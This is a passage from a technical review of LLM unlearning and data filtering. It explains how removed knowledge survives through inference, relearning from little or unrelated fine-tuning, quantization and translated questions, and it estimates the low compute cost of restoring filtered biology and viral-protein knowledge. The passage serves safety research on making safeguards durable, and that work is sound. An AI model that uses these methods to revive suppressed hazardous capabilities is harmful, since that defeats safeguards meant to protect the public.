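| The marriage; Nora and Wyatt being siblings | Yes. They have the same father, so they are siblings, and Nora's mother is Camila. |
| Xavier being Wyatt's father; Camila being Nora's mother | Yes. Nora's father must also be Wyatt's, and his wife is Camila. |
| The marriage; Camila being Nora's mother | No. Nothing left mentions Camila. |
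| Xavier being Wyatt's father; Nora and Wyatt being siblings | No. Nothing left mentions Wyatt. |

At best, then, the model loses three of its six facts: either all those linking Camila to her family or all those linking Wyatt to his. Each additional child adds another pair of facts that together imply the target. The pairs do not overlap, so if Wyatt has n siblings, the developer must remove at least n + 1 facts besides the target.

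Wu and colleagues tested this on an invented network of 100 people, with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on the facts and then tried to unlearn 55 family facts one at a time. Keeping a single fact from being inferred could require removing more than ten. For each target, they found several minimal sets of facts, any one of which would be just enough to remove. They then measured how much each unlearning method had removed of the set it came closest to removing in full.

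When the four methods made the model forget 80% of a minimal set, it kept at most 77% of its other facts, a large loss for the sake of removing one. Even forgetting 80% may not be enough, because a minimal set blocks the inference only if the model forgets all of it. When the researchers asked only that the model forget the target itself, one method succeeded with little other damage, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the fact was fully removed.

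Logical rules also don't capture weaker clues. In the invented network, people usually share their father's surname and often a parent's birthplace. A model that has lost every family fact about Wyatt Ross could still guess from the surname that he is related to Xavier Ross.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and facts from the Harry Potter books. After the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is removed from a model, the model may still contain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched the model's answers and internal activity for chains of other facts that imply it. They then looked for the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every chain they had found, giving a fact more weight if the model was more confident of it.

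Each method received a score from 0, if the supporting chains were as strong as before, to 1, if all of them were broken. On Gemma4-31B, removing only the targets scored between 0.11 and 0.57, depending on the unlearning method. With one method, removing every supporting fact scored 1.00, but the model then scored zero on a reasoning test. With that same method, removing only the minimum set of facts meant to break the chains scored 0.69. The model still gave the same answers as before to about 90% of questions on neighbouring facts, and its reasoning score fell from 81% to 70%. On Qwen3.5-27B, however, removing only the targets damaged most of the chains.

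The approach depends on finding the chains. The search found at least one for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but it missed others. When the researchers raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Both this study and the one by Wu and colleagues measured whether the supporting facts were still in the model, but not how often the model, or a person questioning it, would put them together.

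### Whether a model can re-derive a withheld result

Family facts can be inferred in a few steps, but a mathematical theorem follows from axioms that are in every textbook. This suggests that exclusion becomes harder as models reason better. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that leading models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and to a construction showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. No filter could have withheld these results, because nobody knew them yet. For mathematics, there is a strong argument that a model that can reach results like these should also be able to reach many theorems that a developer has merely left out.

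Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a way to test whether a model can rederive knowledge that has been removed. A developer would use unlearning to remove a theorem, or an algorithm such as Knuth–Morris–Pratt, along with its paraphrases and the intermediate results that lead to it. The model would then try to derive it from basic principles, and a proof checker or a set of hidden tests would judge the result. Yang did not run the experiment. Deciding how much to remove would be hard, because removing too little would let the model succeed from memory and removing too much would take away the mathematics it needs.

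A model can easily appear to derive a fact that it actually remembers. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted earlier findings, as relativity did. Over five episodes, three of them historical, it chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the researchers disguised them; guessing would score 50%. Even with the names disguised, it recognised relativity every time, apparently from the formula. The model is small by current standards, so the result is mainly a warning about how to run such tests. A cleaner test would use a model that has never seen the later discoveries. *Introducing talkie*, which presents a model trained on text from before 1931, suggests testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's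 theory of computing machines.

The main reply to the argument is that much knowledge does not follow from anything else. Uzunoglu and colleagues use Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary ones, which someone has to observe. A model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but it cannot deduce the year *The Shining* came out. The outcome of an experiment can be just as hard to deduce if existing theory allows several outcomes. Practical know-how, such as how bread dough feels when it is ready, may be missing too, but much of it is also missing from unfiltered models because few people write it down. *InquiTree* (2026) offers some empirical support for the reply, since AI research agents did worse on problems from papers published after their training data ended.

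However, models can sometimes infer experimental facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The models exactly recovered some results that were newer than their training data. They recovered more when more of the facts in their fine-tuning data appeared only once. The researchers argue that such results lie between the systematic and the arbitrary, because existing knowledge makes them plausible but does not determine them.

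Their theory also describes the cost of guessing. If a plausible candidate that the model proposes has on average a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of true proposals to false ones is

γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.1, the model produces nine false candidates for every true one. A proof checker can sort valid proofs from invalid ones, but someone with a list of candidate materials has to make and test them. Excluding this kind of experimental knowledge may therefore still make it harder to obtain, even when the model can guess the answer.

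## Why further training revives knowledge that unlearning suppressed

When a model has learned a fact and unlearning has suppressed it, a little further training often brings it back, even if the new training text does not contain it. This is called relearning, and it can happen by accident because people routinely fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes. A filtered model, by contrast, has to pick up a missing fact from stray copies or deduce it from other facts.

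### What unlearning trains a model to do

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Unlearning uses the same machinery with a different loss. One common method is gradient difference, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write as

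loss = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

Here L is the ordinary loss. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The other term keeps it good at predicting the retain set, and α sets that term's weight. With α at 0, this is gradient ascent. The first term can decrease without limit, because the probability of a text can always fall further, such as from one in a million to one in a billion. If training goes on too long, it can damage the whole model.

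Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a built-in brake. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

loss = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log(p(x) / p₀(x)))

The average is over the texts x in the forget set. The model now gives x the probability p(x), and before unlearning it gave p₀(x). β is a positive constant, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The effect is simpler than the formula. Write r for p(x) / p₀(x). Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes down the probability of each text as gradient ascent does, but with the push multiplied by

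2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods agree. With β = 1, the factor drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than it was at the start. NPO therefore mostly stops lowering a text's probability once the model has become unlikely to produce it. Researchers often add a term for the retain set to NPO too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, works on the inside of the model. As a model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. RMU picks a random direction u and a size c, and uses the loss

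loss = average over the forget set of the sum over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the hidden state at token t in a chosen layer. Training on this loss pulls the hidden states for, say, virology text towards the same meaningless point, and the later layers then have little to work with. A second term holds the hidden states for harmless text close to where they were.

None of these losses measures whether the information is still in the weights. A model can reach a low loss by erasing the facts, or by keeping them and learning something that blocks their use. If blocking the facts requires a smaller change than erasing them, training is likely to produce the block first.

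### Recovering facts that the new training left out

If someone retrains a model on facts it had unlearned and it then knows them, the retraining may have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Knowing the year of a treaty doesn't help a model work out the year of an earthquake, so if the model regains the earthquake's year after retraining on the treaty's, it must have kept that year through unlearning.

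They mostly used Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion weights. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers, and tuned each so that it cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Besides the dates, they unlearned parts of MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that gave each other away. For each combination they computed a recovery rate:

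recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are on the facts left out of the retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every method.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 36%. A retrained model with a recovery rate of 88% would then have about 81% of the original's lead over guessing, which is still most of it.

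Deeb and Roger also checked whether retraining can detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the dates still had to be in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. In a separate check, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after similar retraining. Retraining can evidently detect hidden knowledge, and it teaches very little by itself.

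Retraining restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates even after RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%. The retain term, the part of the training loss meant to preserve that material, is therefore not what keeps the information in the weights.

The one exception was a model that had learned the invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, its recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so they may overstate how thoroughly a method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

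A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. The design also does not suit skills such as programming, which cannot be split into independent pieces.

Other experiments from 2024 used training data less closely related to what the model had unlearned. In one, described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters written by a language model. The model could reproduce the passage again, even though the descriptions did not include it. In another, by Deeb and Roger, fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

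In the most extreme result, reported in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues took a model unlearned with RMU and restored most of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the model a technical subject, so the knowledge must still have been there after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as the safety training that teaches a model to refuse.

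Image classifiers provide the cleanest control, because retraining them from scratch takes little enough compute to be practical. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned individual training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the models on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. This happened with a wide variety of unlearning methods. A model retrained without the forgotten images stayed at 50% accuracy on them. The retained images evidently do not contain what a model needs to classify the forgotten ones, so the gain must have come from traces that unlearning had left in the weights. Language models store far more varied knowledge than image classifiers, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

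### Why so little training is enough

Further training may revive suppressed knowledge because unlearning hardly changes the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted how well a method resisted relearning. A related property, linear mode connectivity, also predicted it. Two models have this property if every blend of their weights, from all of one to all of the other, also performs well. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a similar finding, that small changes to the weights are enough to reverse unlearning done with NPO.

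A short distance back to the original weights explains why little training is needed, but not why training on unrelated material should lead there. With billions of weights, a random step almost never points towards one particular earlier state. It might still disrupt a fragile mechanism that blocks the knowledge. Alternatively, forgotten and retained knowledge may share representations, the internal patterns a model uses to process text. Training on retained material would then repair the shared representations and restore the forgotten knowledge too.

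Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, distinguished between these two accounts using networks small enough to read directly. The networks had two layers and learned to recognise whether a list of true and false inputs satisfied at least one of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge and appears as a visible pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers removed a clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a "task vector" (the weight change from training that strengthens the clause) from the original network, or by training a new network to imitate the old one without examples of the clause. They then trained each network for up to 60 passes over new data and counted how many passes it needed to recognise the clause in 80% of cases.

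| How the clause was removed | Passes needed when training on that clause | Passes needed when training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, and 54% never got there |
| Task vector | 10 | 14, and 17% never got there |
| Imitation by a new network | 17 | None got there |

The figures, which are medians, fit the idea of a shallow change well. After gradient ascent or a task vector, the weights for the removed clause pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, while in the imitating network they were unrelated to the original.

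Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes during recovery with those during unlearning. For a clause with four inputs, a random change would on average have about 42% of its length along the line of the earlier change. In the experiments the average was between 91% and 100%, even when the new training data left out the forgotten clause. The measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the weights presumably moved back, since the networks recognised the clause again. Random drift is therefore a poor explanation for the recovery, at least in these experiments. Unlearning changed the weights only slightly, so a small change can reverse it, and training on the other clauses moves the weights in that direction.

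However, the result was the same even for formulas whose clauses had no inputs in common. Whatever the clauses share must then lie within the network, perhaps in neurons that serve several clauses at once. Kodama and colleagues do not explain why unrelated data restores the old pattern or check whether any of this holds in large models, and they leave both questions for later work.

Xiao and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion weights. They broke down the model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much the activity varied along each of them from token to token. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changed the activity along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor ones. They derived an approximate formula for the share of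 the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, relearning will have reversed only about 2% of the change along the second by the time it has reversed 90% along the first. The derivation treats training as roughly linear and assumes that the new training data has the same dominant directions as the forget set. That assumption is plausible for text in general, because the dominant directions reflect what many texts have in common, and it would explain why even loosely related data can revive suppressed knowledge.

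Researchers disagree about how closely a text must relate to the forgotten material to revive it. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR with relearning data at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter trivia, these were a paragraph about Harry, general text about wizards and magic, and Lorem ipsum, a Latin-like filler text. The original results suggested that more relevant text revived more knowledge. Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison and noticed that the three sets differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When they used the same number of steps for each set and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

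According to one paper, similar syntax matters more than a shared topic in reviving unlearned knowledge. The researchers tested this by making a model unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. The researchers then trained one group of models on other questions about the same ten authors, and another on full-name questions about different authors. In models that had unlearned the authors through 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors brought back none of the names, while training on the same kind of question brought them back after a few updates. Similarly worded questions also produced more similar activity inside the model, and training on them changed its weights in more similar directions.

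This comparison has two weaknesses. A question about the same authors might ask where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, but the test gives the birthplace and asks for the name. Fine-tuned models often fail at such reversals, which may partly explain why the first group did badly. The facts also came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning behaves differently on facts learned that way.

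Syntax can't fully explain relearning, because image classifiers and networks trained on logical clauses also relearn, and their data contains no sentences. Lorem ipsum also seems to share little grammar with a question about Hogwarts. Yoon and colleagues did find it about as close as the other texts, but they used a crude measure of similarity, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Shared wording is probably one of several ways in which texts come to share representations, and it may well be an important one for language models. Deeb and Roger, for example, retrained and tested their models in the same multiple-choice format.

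Unlearned models might also be refusing to answer. The online post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for this in models that had unlearned hazardous biology with six different methods, and isolated a clean internal signal for refusal in only one of them. Something else probably blocks the answers in the others.

### How unlearned models hide their answers

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the block itself in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026. They studied individual neurons in public copies of models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Neurons are units that become active on certain inputs and then add a fixed signal to the model's running computation. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

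*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of a test in which Shone and Dunlap questioned 23 unlearned models in two formats. In the usual format, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. In the other, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

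Some of that could come from surface clues such as answer length, which would help a model both before and after unlearning. Better evidence comes from inside the models. Each has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models the researchers made some of the suppressed answers rank first again by returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier behaviour.

They found two main kinds of suppression. In the first, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation, while other text passes through normally. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test work this way. In the second, which gradient ascent and NPO produce, the model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers, then suppress it just before the output. Much of this suppression comes from neurons that are active on all text. Unlearning made these neurons 3 to 50 times as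 active as before, or hundreds of times as active with one method.

An earlier study of RMU, the 2024 online post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, described something like the tripwire. It found that RMU works mostly by flooding the model's internal signal with junk when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. The rest may have stayed missing because RMU also does some real damage to the knowledge, or because the removal was imperfect.

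The other nine of the 23 models may still have contained the knowledge. After unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in a single direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the share rose to between 72% and 84%, according to 凤凰网. The block can therefore also lower the rank of the right answer.

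### Compressed models and translated questions

Suppressed knowledge can also return without any training. To save memory, people often run open-weight models with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.412 to 0.431, rounding to one decimal place would erase the change, because both values become 0.4. If unlearning consists of many small changes, rounding can erase a large share of them and leave a quantized model much like a quantized copy of the original.

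Hu, Kale and colleagues list compression among the ordinary changes that can reveal unlearned knowledge, and Kodama and colleagues cite a paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues whose title calls the effect of quantization on unlearning a "catastrophic failure". A hobbyist who shrinks a model to fit on a laptop could unintentionally undo the unlearning and never notice. The developer can check for this before release by compressing the model in the usual ways and testing each version. Unlearning methods that move the weights further should better survive the rounding involved in quantization, for the same reason that they resist relearning.

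Unlearning does not always carry over between languages. If the forget set is entirely in English, the losses penalise the model only for what it does with English text. Whether it also loses the fact in Korean depends on how much of its internal processing the two languages share, and on whether it learned the fact separately from Korean sources, so the effect probably varies by language. Yoon and colleagues and Hu, Kale and colleagues both cite a 2024 finding by Lynch and colleagues that unlearned models can reveal forgotten information when someone translates the question. A developer could add translations to the forget set, but would have to do so for every language the model knows.

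Rewording a question in the same language can have a similar effect. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study of this.

### Methods that resist relearning

Some newer methods resist relearning much better than those of 2024. Xiao and colleagues had found that relearning easily reverses changes along the dominant directions, so they designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes those directions from the model's internal activity before computing the loss. This pushes the changes into the minor directions. MCU is used on top of other methods, and the best results came from combining it with two of them. One, MLP breaking, trains the layers that are thought to store facts to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. The other, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes common directions from each weight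 update.

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the combinations the same way Deeb and Roger had, by retraining on 80% of the unlearned facts and testing on the rest. The table shows their results for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6% and guessing would score about 25%. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, where the original model scored 65.1%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
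|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After relearning, the model retained about 94% of its original above-chance accuracy with MLP breaking alone and about 20% with the full combination. On biology, accuracy was 58.8% with MLP breaking alone and 26.4%, close to chance, with the full combination. The model lost little general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding it to MLP breaking, without MCU, reduced accuracy after relearning to 37.2% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology. Adding MCU as well lowered accuracy further, but MCU contributed little without CIR. Results on two other models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, were in the same direction.

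This is a real advance, since relearning had undone nearly everything in the earlier tests. But the tests showed resistance to only one kind of training, with a limited budget. By the researchers' formula, changes along minor directions also reverse if training continues long enough, though they argue that the updates along these directions would largely cancel out. They did not test the method against quantization or against prompts designed to extract the knowledge. A determined attacker can also search for training settings that work. In 2024, Deeb and Roger did this with a model whose makers had used RepNoise, a method meant to make models resist fine-tuning, and the model became as accurate as the original model did after fine-tuning.

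Other defences follow from the other explanations of relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues built methods around their finding about distance and report that these resisted relearning better than any earlier methods, though the tests were on image classifiers. Another approach, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and often reduced the model's general ability. Yoon and colleagues instead rewrite the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning, so that the unlearning does not depend on one way of phrasing the content. In their experiments, this reduced relearning from harmless data, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the rest of the model. The rewriting requires few resources and would be easy to combine with other methods.

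Some papers use a harsher test, retraining on the forget set itself. The method in *BLADE* (2026) did very well on TOFU before such retraining, but one pass over the forget set undid some of its effect. This result is hard to interpret, because the forget set contains the answers and any model would have learned something from it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a more useful comparison, with a model retrained from scratch. A model unlearned with its method regained the forgotten answers more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than the retrained model. The difference in speed between its model and the retrained one is a reasonable measure of how much knowledge the method failed to remove.

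How well unlearning must resist further training depends on who can change the weights. If a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders cannot retrain the model, and a block that withstands clever questions may be enough. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model as much as they like, and a method that makes recovery ten times slower may add only a few hours. Filtering the training data has an advantage here, because further training has to teach a filtered model the subject rather than unblock knowledge it already has.

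## How much training it takes to teach a model what was filtered out

To teach a filtered model the missing subject, someone has to train it on text about that subject until it learns the content. The difficulty depends on how much suitable text they can get, how much computing the training takes, and how much useful background the model has already learned. A model trained on cell biology can learn more from a virology paper than one trained only on children's stories.

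### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights without dual-use biology, then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about threat-related biology. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The run took close to 10,000 training steps, more than in any of the earlier studies they compared it with. Each step adjusted the weights once, using 16 passages of 2,048 tokens.

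For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied a safeguard called circuit breaking to an unfiltered model after training. This method trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject while preserving its processing of other text. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after training. The researchers report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards did.

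They then repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did no better on the biology questions than before. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not just blocked from using it.

The main test favored the attacker, because specialists had already selected the papers and used some of them to write the test questions. Also, a higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean that a model has learned the subject. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with false content, hoping that training on the result would reduce the filtered models' knowledge even further. Scores on the biology questions often rose instead. The researchers suspect that exposure to biology vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in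 the questions.

Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model, and compared them with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. Undoing token filtering took 3 times as much text as RMU when the filtering was done by loss masking, and 13 times as much when it was done by removing the words.

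The two teams' measures may explain part of the difference. Rathi and Radford's unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained on the kind of medical paper used in the test. The fine-tuned models could therefore catch up partly by learning the style of those papers, which would help little in answering factual questions.

### From steps to dollars

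Reversing the biology filter would cost less than $100 in computing, according to an estimate by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. This is compatible with resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, because each step costs less than a cent. To convert steps into dollars, begin with the number of tokens:

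10,000 steps × 16 passages × 2,048 tokens ≈ 328 million tokens

The actual run used 305 million tokens, or about 9,300 steps. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the run needed

6 × 6.86 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion such operations a second. In their cost calculations, Maiwald and colleagues assume that training reaches 34% of this speed, or about 336 trillion operations a second, and that an H100 costs $4 an hour to rent. On those assumptions, the run takes about 10.4 hours and costs about $41. Each step takes four seconds and costs less than half a cent. O'Brien and colleagues measured their pretraining and found that it used about 8.3 operations per weight, partly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate, the run would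 cost about $58.

Maiwald and colleagues based their estimate on O'Brien and colleagues' report that fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the time for all four runs, which puts one full run at close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run had taken 17 hours, one run would cost $170, but the calculation from the number of operations supports the lower figure.

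The number of steps is useful for comparing safeguards but a poor guide to the effort involved. The fine-tuning used only about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They describe their models as resistant up to 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat the full run as enough to restore the lost performance. If full recovery takes longer, the cost rises in proportion, but a run twice as long would still cost only about $80 to $120.

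The price of computing doesn't include the cost of the training text. Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available, which may not be true, and that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, from which they infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. This estimate is loose because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and nobody has measured how much worse a cheaper dataset would work. Still, the text could easily cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

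### Restoring viral proteins

For some subjects, the training text is free to download. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and public databases contain tens of millions of these strings. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Developers often release such models with open weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data to make misuse harder.

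Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested this safeguard in an October 2026 study. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. One filter removed all 434,907 viral sequences, or 0.9% of the data. A broader filter also removed their close relatives from other organisms, bringing the total removed to 4.8%.

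Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins but had almost no effect on other proteins. The researchers also measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the largest model, removing the viral sequences lowered average agreement by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it essentially unchanged for the rest. Much of the damage was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best.

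The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The largest model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to recover its ability to predict hidden letters, which cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points. Its average performance on mutations recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23 at the same rates, though its performance on some individual mutation tests had still not recovered by the end of the run.

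The filtered model also regained some ability without training on any viral proteins. When the researchers fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, but only 33% on a separate set of viral tests. Mutations presumably have some effects that are common to all proteins, and the filter had left plenty of data for learning them. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still scored lower.

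These results apply to full fine-tuning of one type of protein model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody knows how a change in those scores would affect a person's ability to cause harm. Still, the results give little reason to rely on filtering alone when data on a subject is public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Data controls might work fairly well, since leaving out some viral families had little effect on a model's performance on the others. If a model needs data on a family to predict it well, training on related families can't make up for that missing data.

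### Larger models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same in language models with up to 5 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. In the protein study, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral mutations without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. On non-viral mutations, the gain was about 0.23 with or without filtering.

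Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. When a small model gets better at predicting virology papers, it does so mostly by learning general patterns of language, which it could learn from any text. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology, which the filter has removed.

The effect of model size on recovery is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when they tested protein models on predicting hidden letters. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, as developers usually do, whereas every protein model was trained on about 315 billion tokens.

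Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical documents and gave each model about 20 tokens of pretraining per weight. The filtered model needed 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered one at 113 million weights, and 100,000 at about 1 billion. The amount of text fell by only about a quarter, but its share of pretraining fell about twelvefold because the larger model had so much more pretraining. Retraining can therefore take more computation even as its share of pretraining falls, because a larger model needs more computation to process each token.

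The two studies still partly disagree, because larger protein models also needed more tokens in absolute terms, at least up to 650 million weights. Beyond that size, the evidence is weaker. The 3-billion-weight model took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations to recover, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for the 650-million-weight model, but it also used 4.1 times as many operations per token. Dividing by 4.1 to adjust for this gives 3.4 to 5.9 × 10¹⁸, which contains the smaller model's range, so the two models may have needed the same amount of data. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but they also had more to regain.

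No study has measured recovery at the size of today's leading models. If a model a hundred times larger than O'Brien and colleagues' model needed the same 305 million tokens, fine-tuning it would cost about $4,000, which would deter some hobbyists but few organisations.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

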